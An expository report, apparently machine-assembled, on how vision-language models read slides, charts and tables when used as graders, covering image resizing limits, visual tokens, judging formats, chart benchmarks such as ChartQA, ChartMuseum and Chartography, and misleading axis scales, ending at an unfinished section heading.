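# How well vision-language models read slides, charts and dense tables when they grade professional work

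## How a vision-language model reads a page and what a terminal grader does

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of such models. People mostly use VLMs to describe pictures, transcribe documents and answer questions about charts, but developers also use them as judges, which score or compare work made by people or other models. A judge usually receives a deliverable (a finished piece of professional work such as a slide deck, report, chart or workbook) as one or more images.

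*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reliably VLMs evaluate other models' output, notes that VLM judges are cheaper than people and easier to scale. Developers use their verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and as the reward in training, which is the number a model is trained to increase. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025), from Microsoft's PowerPoint group, describes similar uses for slides, where a judge picks among candidate drafts, guides the next revision or supplies the training reward. All of these uses depend on the judge reading the page correctly, and a page goes through several changes before a model reads it.

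The example in this section is a single slide measuring 13.33 by 7.5 inches, PowerPoint's widescreen format. Its title is "Revenue grew 12% in 2025". Below the title, a bar chart shows five years of revenue, with $50 million for 2024 and $56 million for 2025. At the bottom is a footnote in 9-point type with the text "2023 figures restated. 2025 excludes discontinued operations. All in $ million." A reader who misses the footnote will take the 12% for a like-for-like comparison.

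### From file to image

The slide starts as a native file, the editable original, here a PPTX. Software can read its text, numbers and positions exactly, and the chart has a small worksheet behind it that stores the values 50 and 56. Rendering turns the file into an image and discards the worksheet. The judge then sees the bars only as coloured rectangles and must estimate their heights against an axis, unless the values are printed on them. Rendering also removes speaker notes, animations and the formulas behind table cells.

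The image can also differ from what the file specifies. When Kang and colleagues built their test of slide reading from 100 public decks, they queried PowerPoint for font sizes after it had laid out each slide, rather than relying only on the file's code. They did this partly because PowerPoint's AutoFit feature can shrink text to fit a box, so a footnote set at 9 points may come out smaller. A renderer that lacks the author's font will also substitute another, which can push text out of its box in the judge's image even though it fits in the author's copy.

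Some pipelines skip the image altogether, perhaps without the developer noticing. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* guide, the company's API extracts only text from a PPTX sent to it directly, not charts or embedded pictures. A judge would therefore receive the example slide's title and footnote but not its bars. For a spreadsheet, the API parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. For a PDF, it provides both the extracted text and an image of each page. A judge given the PDF may therefore take the footnote from the text without reading it from the image, so good performance in that set-up is weak evidence of how well a judge reads screenshots.

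When the pipeline does produce an image, someone has to choose its size. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so at 960 by 540 pixels, or 72 pixels per inch, the slide's 9-point footnote is 9 pixels high. At 1920 by 1080 it is 18 pixels high. Those heights run from the top of a tall letter to the bottom of a "g". A digit in most typefaces is about 70% as tall, so the model has roughly 6 pixels of height to tell a 3 from an 8 at the smaller image size and 13 at the larger.

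The smaller size is realistic, since Kang and colleagues used a 960 by 540 frame. They told the models in the prompt that the screenshot had 72 dots per inch because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes an image's metadata to the model. A judge needs that scale to work out from pixels whether footnotes are at least 9 points high.

### What the provider does to the image

The provider may shrink the image after the developer sends it. The limits below are those the providers documented in the second half of 2026.

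According to Anthropic's *Vision*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards process images at up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, a unit explained below. The limits for all other Claude models are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The system scales down any larger image until it satisfies both limits, and for most images the token limit determines the final size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are within the lower edge limit, but the page would use 2,145 tokens, so models with the lower limits receive it at 924 by 1,307 pixels. Nine-point type on that page shrinks from about 16 pixels to 14.

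The API does this without notice by default. Developers can set an option that makes it return an error for an oversized image instead, but the option doesn't cover PDFs, whose pages Anthropic converts to images at sizes the developer doesn't control. If a request contains more than 20 images, Anthropic advises keeping every side to 3,000 pixels or less, because the API then applies a stricter size limit and rejects images that exceed it. A developer would have to split a 25-slide deck rendered at 3840 by 2160 across several requests or lower its resolution.

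OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail for an image. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" shrinks the image to fit a square of 512 pixels, "high" allows up to 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and "original" keeps the image's dimensions up to 65,535 pixels a side. At "original", the API rejects images above 30,000 patches. The default is equivalent to "original" on Astra, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, but "high" on GPT-5.4. For older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both of which Kang and colleagues tested, the API instead reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels.

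Applied to the example slide, these rules give the following sizes. The last column is arithmetic from the documented limits.

| Image sent (pixels) | Model and setting | Image after resizing | Height of 9-point type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 × 540 | Claude, either tier; GPT-6 Astra, high or original | unchanged | 9 px |
| 1920 × 1080 | GPT-6 Astra, low | 512 × 288 | 5 px |
| 1920 × 1080 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, high | 1365 × 768 | 13 px |
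| 1920 × 1080 | Claude before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 14 px |
| 1920 × 1080 | Claude 4.7 and later; GPT-6 Astra, high or original | unchanged | 18 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | Claude before 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 14 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | GPT-6 Astra, high | about 2100 × 1180 | 20 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 24 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | GPT-6 Astra, original | unchanged | 36 px |

Quadrupling the pixels from 1920 by 1080 to 3840 by 2160 gains nothing with an older Claude model. A higher size limit doesn't help when the image is rendered small, because neither company's resizing step enlarges an image that already fits. A pipeline that renders at 960 by 540 therefore gives the newest and oldest models the same 9-pixel footnote.

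Google sets a token budget for each image instead of a pixel limit. Google's *Media resolution* gives Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models a default of 1,120 tokens per image, with options of 280, 560 and 2,240. The default for a PDF page is 560. Google recommends the medium and high settings for charts and dense documents, but it also says that quality on ordinary PDFs levels off at 560 tokens and that a higher setting rarely improves text recognition. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company hosting the model sets the limit. Cerebras, for example, limits images to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels and 2,304 tokens when it serves the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its dedicated service, and notes that configurations vary. A model's name alone therefore isn't enough to determine what resolution a judge worked at.

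Smaller images are cheaper to read, which is a reason to shrink them. By Anthropic's figures, a high-resolution image can use about three times as many tokens as the same image on an older model, and the company suggests shrinking images when the task does not need fine detail. On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, reading a thousand slides at 1920 by 1080 costs about $10.80. That is little for a benchmark, but a training run may need a very large number of grades. Compression is another way to economise, but Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

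### Patches and visual tokens

The model does not process the image pixel by pixel. It divides the image into small squares, called patches, and encodes them as visual tokens, each of which is a list of numbers that plays the same part in the model's computation as a token of text. In Claude's case one patch of 28 by 28 pixels makes one visual token. The number of tokens for an image is the width divided by 28, rounded up, times the height divided by 28, rounded up:

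- at 960 × 540: 35 × 20 = 700 tokens
- at 1920 × 1080: 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens

The footnote has about 80 characters. If a character is on average half as wide as the type is high, the line is 360 points long, or 5 inches. At 960 by 540, the line occupies 360 by 9 pixels and spans 13 patches. Each patch holds about six characters, and the text fills only a third of its height. At 1920 by 1080, the line is 720 pixels long and spans 26 patches, with about three characters in each. On an older Claude model, which shrinks the larger image to 1456 by 819, it spans 20 patches, with about four characters in each.

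Patch boundaries fall every 28 pixels, regardless of where the text is. A line 18 pixels high will cross a boundary more often than not. When it does, 52 patches cover the line, and the top and bottom of a digit fall in different tokens. Tables have the opposite problem. At 72 pixels per inch, a patch is 28 points high, so in a table set in 9-point type with 12 points from one row to the next, one patch covers parts of two or three rows. The model must work out from a single token which number belongs to which row.

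Google's guide does not give a patch size for Gemini, but the token budget allows a similar estimate. If 1,120 tokens are spread evenly over the slide's 100 square inches, each covers a square about 0.3 inches wide, or between four and five characters of the footnote. At 560 tokens, each square is nearly seven characters wide. Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, adds a step. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the model averages every three-by-three block of neighbouring patches into one visual token, so a budget of 280 tokens corresponds to at most 2,520 patches.

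These counts measure how much text shares a token, not whether the model will misread it. Encoders can learn to pack several characters into one token, as they must for a VLM to transcribe a page. But each token is a vector of the same length whether its patch contains blank background or six characters of small print. The judge cannot recover what the encoder leaves out unless it can crop and enlarge the image and look again, as in Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*. OpenAI lists small text among its models' weaknesses, along with graphs whose lines differ by colour or by being solid, dashed or dotted, and says that object counts may be approximate.

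### The verdict, and who checks it

The model uses the visual tokens and the written instructions to produce its verdict as text, which can be as short as one number. Kang and colleagues asked their judges for a whole number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 100. They described the ends of the scale with terms such as "very poor" and "excellent" and listed a few points to consider, including whether the font size suited the viewing distance. A number alone doesn't show which words or bars the judge read. In other designs, the judge also justifies its grade, or marks a list of requirements (a rubric) one by one.

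A rubric criterion is a requirement that is graded separately. For the example slide, one criterion might be "the growth rate in the title agrees with the chart" and another "the slide discloses that 2025 excludes discontinued operations". A false pass occurs when the judge marks a criterion as met when it is not, for instance if the title said 21% and the judge accepted it. A false fail occurs when the judge marks a criterion as unmet when the work meets it. A judge that could not read the footnote would probably make this error on the disclosure criterion, and the author of a correct slide would lose the mark.

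The harm from either error depends on what happens after grading. If the judge's comments go back to the author for another draft, or a person reviews the grades, someone may notice that the footnote was there all along. A terminal grader is a judge whose verdict on the finished work is the final score or the training reward, with no later check. On a benchmark, its misreadings become part of the published result. In training, they change what the model learns, because a slide that wrongly passes earns the same reward as a good one. Anthropic advises developers not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision. A terminal grader that checks the figures in a financial deck is doing such a task without that oversight.

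### Single-answer, pairwise and reference-guided judging

Khan and colleagues sort current practice into three formats, which differ in what the judge has in front of it.

In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one piece of work. It receives the revenue slide and the instructions and returns a score, such as 4 out of 5. This is the most common format. The judge can compare the slide only with the instructions and what it learned in training.

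In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two pieces of work. For example, two models each make the revenue slide, one with the footnote and one without, and the judge picks the one with the footnote. Comparing the two images can help the judge notice something it would have missed in either alone. But the result is only relative, so one slide still wins even if both titles give the wrong growth rate. Judges can also favour a candidate because it comes first or second, so Khan and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped.

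In reference-guided scoring, the judge scores the work against a correct example, such as an analyst's own slide showing 50, 56 and 12%. This gives the judge the right figures, provided it can read them off the reference. But many open-ended tasks have no good reference, and a sound slide may lose marks for arranging the material differently. In Khan and colleagues' tests of models from early 2026, single-answer scoring missed the most planted errors.

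### Finding, reading and applying

To grade the example slide's title correctly, a judge must find the bars for 2024 and 2025, read 50 and 56 from them, and base its verdict on the comparison.

A judge makes a locating error when it looks at the wrong cell, mark or region, such as the 2023 bar instead of the one for 2024. It makes a recognition error when it finds the right place but misreads what is there, such as taking a 50 for a 60. Both errors can produce the same wrong number, but they need different fixes. Larger type helps with recognition but does much less for a judge that loses its row halfway across a wide table. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat location as a separate weakness in their guides. Anthropic calls the positions that Claude returns approximate, and OpenAI says that its models struggle with precise spatial localisation.

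A judge model may read an error correctly and still not lower the grade. Khan and colleagues tested for this by having a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether the written justifications of a Gemini-based judge mentioned an error in the work. In some cases the judge had described the error without lowering the score for it, more often in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison. But the detection rate rose only marginally when every error the judge mentioned was counted as detected, so in most of the misses the justification contained no sign that the judge had noticed anything wrong. The judge graded answers about images and also pictures generated from text, but no slide decks, where the proportions may differ.

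A score alone is not enough to tell which of these failures occurred, or whether any did. A judge that passes every title without looking at the bars will be right about every title that is correct. To find out whether a judge reads the page, an evaluator has to give it work with an error in a known place or ask it directly what the page contains.

### Answering a question and checking someone's chart

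Most chart benchmarks use direct questions, which is a different task from grading. A benchmark might pair the revenue chart with the question "What was revenue in 2024?" The question specifies what to look for and where, and implies that an answer exists. The model makes one reading, and software compares it with a stored answer.

A judge that must decide whether the chart is accurate gets no such directions. It has to work out what could be wrong: the five bar heights, the axis, the units, the arithmetic in the title, or the footnote that qualifies it. It needs the correct values from outside the image, usually from the source data or the task brief, and must match each one to a mark. The 12% figure is already in the title, so a model can repeat it without measuring any bars. A model that skips the reading in a question-answering test will usually get the answer wrong, but a judge that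 skips it and finds no fault will pass the slide, which is the correct verdict on most sound work.

A high score on chart questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model can grade charts than it first appears. A low score does suggest that it will grade them poorly, because a model that misreads a bar when asked about that bar alone is unlikely to catch an error in it unprompted. Grading is closer to answering a chart question when the rubric specifies what to check. A criterion such as "the chart shows revenue of $56 million for 2025" gives the mark and the expected value, so the judge only has to confirm one reading. If the criterion is "the chart accurately reflects the accounts", the judge has to find every discrepancy itself.

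## Chart question-answering benchmarks

The score on a chart question-answering benchmark is the percentage of a model's answers that match the stored answers. Evaluators check for a match with either a fixed rule or a second model that judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. According to *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), researchers use this task more than any other to measure how well VLMs understand charts. Much of the published evidence on chart reading therefore comes from these benchmarks.

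### ChartQA and the 5% tolerance

ChartQA dates from 2022 and was for several years the most widely used chart question-answering benchmark. It pairs real bar, line and pie charts with questions, some written by people and others generated by machine. Most of the questions require the model to find a value or do a little arithmetic, such as subtracting one bar's value from another's.

ChartQA scores numeric answers by relaxed accuracy, which accepts any answer within 5% of the reference value. Some tolerance makes sense because two careful people will read slightly different heights from a bar with no printed value, but 5% is generous by the standards of professional work.

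Suppose the revenue slide from the previous section showed its bars, $50 million for 2024 and $56 million for 2025, without printed values. The rule accepts readings within 5%, which means $47.5 million to $52.5 million for the first bar and $53.2 million to $58.8 million for the second. A model that answers $48 million and $58 million therefore gets both questions right, but its readings imply 21% growth when the true figure is 12%. A judge using those readings would pass a slide whose title claimed 21% growth and fail one with the correct title.

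Other accepted pairs of readings give growth anywhere from 1% to 24%. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports that ParseBench, a test of charts inside PDF pages, allows a margin of 1% by default. Even at 1%, accepted readings of the two bars could give any growth rate between about 10% and 14%. If the question is about the growth rate itself, the 5% rule accepts only 11.4% to 12.6%. How strict the rule is therefore depends on how someone happened to word the question.

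The allowed error is also a percentage of the stored answer, regardless of the axis range. If a line chart of a website's uptime has an axis from 95% to 100% and the stored answer is 98%, any reading on the axis counts as correct. For values near zero, the rule is too strict, since a model would have to read a profit margin of 0.4% to within 0.02 percentage points.

ChartQA is now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 90.5% on it. Scores are high partly because many ChartQA charts print the numbers next to the marks, so a model can answer without judging a height or an angle. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down only the text printed on each ChartQA chart, without seeing the question. They then gave it the question and that text, but no image. It scored 74.1%, compared with 87.4% when it could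 see the charts, so only about 13 points of its score depended on anything beyond the printed text.

### CharXiv, ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum

Three later benchmarks were meant to be harder, each in a different way.

CharXiv (2024) has 2,323 figures from scientific preprints and five questions on each. Four are descriptive, covering basic elements such as axis labels, and one requires reasoning across several parts of the figure. A language model checks the answers. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 84.5% on the descriptive questions but only 47.1% on the reasoning ones. Wang, Xia and colleagues, who built the benchmark, reported human accuracy of 80.5% on the reasoning questions.

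ChartQAPro (2025), a successor to ChartQA by some of the same researchers, has 1,341 charts from 157 websites. A third of them are dashboards or infographics, which are closer to business slides than single bar charts are. People wrote the first questions, used GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude to generate more, and then edited the results. The 1,948 questions include multiple-choice items, conversations in which each question builds on the last, and claims to mark as true or false. The model also has to recognise when the chart doesn't contain the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA but 55.8% on ChartQAPro. People also had trouble settling the answers. A second annotator checked each one and at first agreed with the original annotator 66% of the time, and the two then revised the questions and answers until they agreed. Like ChartQA, ChartQAPro accepts numerical answers within 5% of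 the correct value.

For ChartMuseum (2025), 13 computer scientists wrote 1,162 questions about 928 charts from 184 websites, without help from a language model. Each question took about 20 minutes, including review, and had to have at least four possible answers so that guessing would rarely work. Three people answered each question in a sample of 100, and the majority answer was right 93% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0% on the full test. When Tang and colleagues repeated the text-only experiment on ChartMuseum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped from 61.3% to 15.2%, so these questions do require the model to see the chart.

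All three are now much easier for models. The July 2026 column below gives results that Garre and colleagues report from an analysis by Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI. The models had no tools.

| Benchmark | Charts / questions | Best score at launch | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | 2,323 / 11,615 | 47.1% on reasoning (GPT-4o) | 93% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,341 / 1,948 | 55.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 72% |
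| ChartMuseum | 928 / 1,162 | 63.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 86% |

The two CharXiv scores may not be comparable. Garre and colleagues don't say whether 93% is for reasoning questions alone or for all five questions on each chart. The two measures can differ a lot, because four of the five questions are easy. GPT-4o's launch results come to 77% when pooled across all five. If the 93% is for reasoning alone, the best models now score about 12 points above humans.

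High scores on CharXiv may overstate how well models read unfamiliar scientific figures. Mercor, a company that makes evaluations for AI developers, has extended CharXiv and publishes scores on both versions for four 2026 models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8-Max. They score between 92.1% and 94.6% on the original and between 82.7% and 82.9% on the extension. Mercor's added questions may be harder, and the original questions, public since 2024, may also be in the models' training data. Mercor doesn't separate the two explanations or state whether the models had tools. The models' scores on the extension are close to the 80.5% that people scored on the original, but nobody has published a human score on the extension.

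Developers have begun to stop using these benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers four benchmarks that involve images, and CharXiv isn't among them. Garre and colleagues argue that many of the remaining errors on the older benchmarks come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. They don't count these mistakes, and their company has an interest in showing that the field needs a new benchmark, but the problem is plausible for ChartQAPro in particular because its annotators often disagreed at first.

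### Chartography

Surge AI released its benchmark, Chartography, in July 2026. It has 100 charts, each with one question written by someone who uses such charts at work. The charts include candlestick charts of share prices, contour maps, Kaplan–Meier curves (which show the share of patients still alive over time) and Sankey diagrams (in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow). Three other experts checked each question and its answer.

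The expert who wrote the question set the range of acceptable answers according to how precisely the chart can be read, instead of using a blanket 5% margin, and the reviewers confirmed the range. On a wind-speed map where the answer is 150 mph, the accepted range might be 140 to 150. The 5% rule would have rejected 141 and accepted 157. On a children's growth chart, the accepted range for the median height of four-year-old girls is 100 to 101 cm. The 5% rule would have accepted about 96 to 106 cm, which includes heights well above and well below average. For the temperature at which a compound forms in an alloy, the experts allowed 330 to 370 °C, slightly more than 5% either way. Half of the answers have such ranges, and the rest are exact numbers or categories such as a ranking.

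Each model answered every question 20 times, without tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the replies with the experts' answers. Garre and colleagues didn't show this judge the charts, so that it couldn't substitute its own reading for the expert's. This was a sensible precaution, because Gemini 3.5 Flash passed only 35.9% of the trials when it took the test itself.

On Surge AI's *Chartography*, the best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45.0%, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0%. By the autumn of 2026, the leaders on the live leaderboard were Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Of the 42 models listed, only four score above 50%, and 34 score below 35%. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as Astra, scores 29.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 10.2%. A developer who picks a cheaper model to grade thousands of charts in a training run may therefore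 get one that reads charts much less accurately than the leaders.

Anthropic's test results broadly match Surge AI's. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 29.6%, compared with 27.3% on the leaderboard. The model scored 83.0% when it could crop the image and run code. The median image is 990 pixels wide, so the size limits described earlier would not affect the typical chart.

Chartography isn't a representative sample of the charts in slide decks. It includes a question only if at least one leading model failed it in a meaningful way, which lowers scores by design. It also includes wind roses and three-dimensional surface plots, which few business presentations contain. With only 100 questions, a score of 71% could differ by up to about 9 points on another set drawn in the same way. The published margins of error are around 1 point, which is much too narrow to cover that difference if they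 reflect only how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same questions.

Surge AI has published the charts and answers, and developers now know what kind of question to train for. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 39 points higher than Claude Opus 5. Some of that gain may be specific to this style of test, and the leaderboard alone doesn't show how much carries over to other charts.

### Reading marks and reading text

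Tang and colleagues distinguish between textual and visual reasoning, which explains much of the pattern in these scores. If the revenue slide has "50" and "56" printed above its bars, a model can reason textually by transcribing the numbers and doing the rest in words. If the bars have no numbers, the model has to reason visually by comparing their heights with each other or with the axis.

Models in 2025 were much better at textual questions about charts than visual ones. On ChartMuseum, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 87.8% of the textual questions correctly but only 53.3% of the visual ones, and GPT-4.1 answered 78.9% and 37.1%. People got 56 of 57 visual questions right.

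The gap has almost certainly narrowed since. ChartMuseum's test set has 1,000 questions, 510 of them mainly visual. If the July 2026 score of 86% is for that set, the best model got 140 questions wrong. Even if all 140 were visual, it would have answered 370 of the 510 correctly, or 73%. That is 20 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score a year earlier, and the best model's actual score on visual questions is probably higher.

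Tang and colleagues also examined 50 errors each by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding textual questions. In about a third of Claude's errors and just over a quarter of Gemini's, the model located the wrong marks, for instance by matching a colour in the legend to the wrong line. Mistakes in comparing sizes or positions were about as common. In 16% of its errors, Claude missed the intended visual shortcut and often tried to estimate exact values instead. A person can see which of two bars is taller without working out their values, but a model that estimates both values first can get the order wrong if either estimate is off.

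### Crowded charts

Charts become harder for models to read as the number of plotted elements grows. Tang and colleagues generated charts without text, such as sets of histograms, and varied how many they drew in one image, either side by side or on top of each other. A typical task was to list the histograms with a long tail to the left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms increased from four to nine, while people's accuracy hardly changed.

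Newer models show a similar weakness on professional charts. Garre and colleagues describe a Sankey diagram in which several flows fed into one sector. Every model they tested found the largest flow but missed three thinner ones beside it, and failed the question. On a wind rose, a circular chart showing how often the wind blows from each direction, one model had to name the three directions with the longest periods of strong wind. It got south and south-southwest right but named the neighbouring southwest, which had almost no strong wind, and missed a longer segment to the west.

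A slide with one series of five bars is unlikely to cause this kind of trouble. The risk is greater with a dashboard of a dozen small panels, or a line chart with eight products in similar shades of blue. A judge that overlooks the thinnest line in such a chart will also miss any error in that line.

### Values without printed labels

A model can find the right mark and still get the value wrong, which this report calls a recognition error. Garre and colleagues found such errors often. Models chose the correct curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or confused one axis label with the next. The researchers suggest this may happen because models mistake the interval between tick marks, treat a logarithmic or other nonlinear axis as linear, or round to the nearest printed number.

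Some of these failures are small. On the growth chart, one model followed the right curve and answered 101.5 cm, half a centimetre above the accepted range. Garre and colleagues give the experts' answer as 101.0 cm, while Surge AI's launch announcement gives 100.5 cm, though both give the same accepted range. Chartography gives no partial credit, so the 101.5 cm answer scores the same as an answer of 44 feet to an engineering question whose correct answer is 30 feet.

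The problem also occurs with basic charts. *ChartRevive* (2026) tested how well models recover the contents of computer-generated charts of five basic types. The models extracted text well but struggled with quantitative values. On ChartBench, an older benchmark that Garre and colleagues discuss, accuracy fell sharply when its creators removed the printed values from charts.

ChartMuseum provides little evidence about this skill, despite its emphasis on visual reasoning. It leaves out questions that require reading a number from an unlabelled mark, unless the mark lines up with a labelled tick on the axis, so that every question has one indisputable answer with no margin of error. It could include "In which year did revenue grow the most?" about the revenue slide, but not "What was revenue in 2025?", because 56 falls between two ticks. This makes scoring cleaner, but a model could get every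 question right and still be unable to distinguish a bar at 56 from one at 58. A judge that has to check a chart against a spreadsheet needs to make that distinction, so an 86% score on ChartMuseum is poor evidence that it will do the job well.

Low resolution doesn't explain such errors on simple charts. Suppose the plot on the revenue slide takes up half the height of a 960 by 540 image and its axis runs from 0 to 60. Each million dollars is 4.5 pixels high, so the bars for 56 and 58 differ by 9 pixels. The image therefore contains enough detail to tell them apart, even at the low resolution that Kang and colleagues used for slides. The model can still go wrong when relating the top of a bar to an axis some distance away.

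### Errors inside sound reasoning

A misread value often appears in an otherwise correct answer. Garre and colleagues describe models that chose the right curve, formula and procedure but misread one number and ended up outside the accepted range. Such errors are easy to miss when reviewing the model's explanation, because nearly every step is correct. The same would apply to a judge's written justification. For example, "The bars show growth from 48 to 58, which is consistent with the 21% in the title" would be logical even if the judge had misread a bar.

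Longer reasoning does not reliably correct a misreading. Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at both normal and high reasoning effort. High effort helped 11 of them, but the median gain was only 4.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was the main exception, with its score rising from 14.1% to 29.6%. When they examined the models' reasoning, they found that longer answers often kept the original misreading and reasoned further from it.

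Some of the failures come from missing domain knowledge rather than from misreading the chart. The engineering question whose answer is 30 feet is about a riprap apron, a layer of stones that prevents erosion where a drainage pipe ends. The flow in the question is below the range plotted for that size of pipe. In such cases, engineers take the lowest plotted value on the curve, 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet. Many models instead extended the curve beyond its end, and the one that answered 44 feet also made up its own formula. A judge that grades specialist charts needs to know such conventions, or the rubric must state them.

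### Using a chart score to choose a judge

For ordinary charts with printed values, the scores suggest that the best models of 2026 will usually read a legible "56" above a bar and match it to the right year. Developers can't assume the same of every model, and the text still has to be large enough in the image.

A benchmark score is the share of answers within a set margin of the correct value. For charts without printed values, a developer most needs to know how far off the readings are, and the score doesn't show this. A judge whose readings are usually within 2% could safely check a claim that revenue doubled, but not one that it grew by 12%. The developer would have to measure the judge's typical error on charts like those it will grade and compare it with the smallest discrepancy that matters for the grade. Some criteria depend on differences too small for anyone to read from the chart.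 On the revenue slide, for example, a 2025 figure of 56.0 would differ from one of 55.9 by less than half a pixel at the smaller image size.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Gemini 4 Argon's 71.6% on Chartography could mean that it always gets the same 72% or so of questions right and always fails the rest, or that it gets each question right about 72% of the time. In the second case, a developer could reduce errors by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but in the first, repeated runs would give the same wrong answers. Every model got the Sankey diagram wrong, which suggests that at least some failures recur on every run, and switching to another company's model would not have helped with that diagram.

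Finally, these benchmarks assume that the chart is correct. Even ChartQAPro's 244 true-or-false questions, which come closest to grading, ask the model only to check a claim against a chart, much as a judge would check the revenue slide's title against its bars. A model that guesses will get about half of these questions right if true and false claims are equally common. But the chart in a deliverable may itself be wrong. A bar may be drawn from last year's data, or an axis may exaggerate the growth. A judge that reads every mark correctly and finds that the title matches will then still pass a bad slide.

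## Controlled tests of axis scales and misleading charts

A chart can plot every value correctly and still mislead, because the height of a mark shows a value only when read against the axis. Several research groups have tested how well models read such charts, often by plotting the same data twice, once with a sound axis and once with a misleading one.

### How an axis changes what a mark means

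On an ordinary bar chart the axis starts at zero, so a bar twice as tall represents twice the value. A truncated axis starts above zero, so the heights are no longer proportional to the values. If the axis starts at 50, bars for 52 and 55 rise 2 and 5 units above the baseline, and the second is two and a half times as tall although its value is only 5.8% larger. A model that reads the tick labels gets 52 and 55, while one that compares heights gets an increase of 150%.

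On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and the point halfway between 10 and 100 is about 32, rather than 55 as on a linear axis. This suits data that range from tens to millions, but it makes large changes look small. On an axis from 1 to 1,000, a doubling takes up only a tenth of the height.

An inverted axis puts larger values at the bottom, so a rising line means the values are falling. This is normal for league positions, where first place belongs at the top, but most people would misread it on a revenue chart. A dual-axis chart has two vertical scales, such as revenue on the left and customer numbers on the right. The chart's creator can choose the range of each scale freely, so the point where the two lines cross is arbitrary.

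### CHART-6 and the comparison with people

Psychologists and visualization researchers wrote tests of these skills for people long before VLMs could attempt them. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) combined five such tests with a sample of ChartQA to make CHART-6, which has 851 items. They gave each item ten times to OpenAI's GPT-4V and seven smaller open models from the BLIP-2, LLaVA, Pix2Struct and MatCha families. All eight models are now far behind the leading ones, so their scores are only of historical interest.

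The last column below shows how far GPT-4V's accuracy fell short of people's when answers in an unusable format counted as wrong.

| Test | Items | Content | People tested | GPT-4V's shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | Simple bar, line and pie charts and icon arrays | 1,135 | 58 |
| VLAT | 53 | Values, trends and comparisons on 12 chart types | the same 1,135 | 12 |
| CALVI | 60 | 45 misleading charts and 15 ordinary ones | 497 | 37 |
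| HOLF | 384 | Values, comparisons and ranges on bar charts | 531 | 37 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | Similar questions on bar, line and scatter plots | 1,743 | 14 |
| ChartQA-Human | 125 | Numerical questions from ChartQA | 50 | 26 |

The VLAT gap is small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives CALVI and HOLF the same gap and the same margin of error, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Format also accounts for part of the shortfall. When Verma and colleagues dropped the unusable answers, GPT-4V's gap on ChartQA-Human shrank from 26 points to 6.

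GPT-4V beat people on multiple-choice questions about bubble charts and stacked area charts, and on numerical questions about pie charts. It did worse than people on most other chart types, with some of the widest gaps on stacked bars and icon arrays (grids of small symbols that show a proportion). People also did better on all three kinds of task: finding a value, doing arithmetic with several values, and drawing a statistical conclusion such as the strength of a trend.

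CALVI is the most relevant test for axes because its misleading charts include unsuitable scale ranges and reversed scales. Pix2Struct, a small model, scored within a point of people on the misleading items for which it gave a usable answer, but 42 points below them on the ordinary items. Its near-human score on the misleading items is little evidence of skill, because CALVI's designers expected many people to fail them.

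Verma and colleagues also compared human and model errors item by item. On CALVI, GPT-4V's accuracy on each item had a correlation of 0.31 with people's accuracy, while two random halves of the human sample agreed almost perfectly. A developer who checks a judge only on charts that people find tricky could therefore miss many of its errors.

### From GPT-4V to GPT-5

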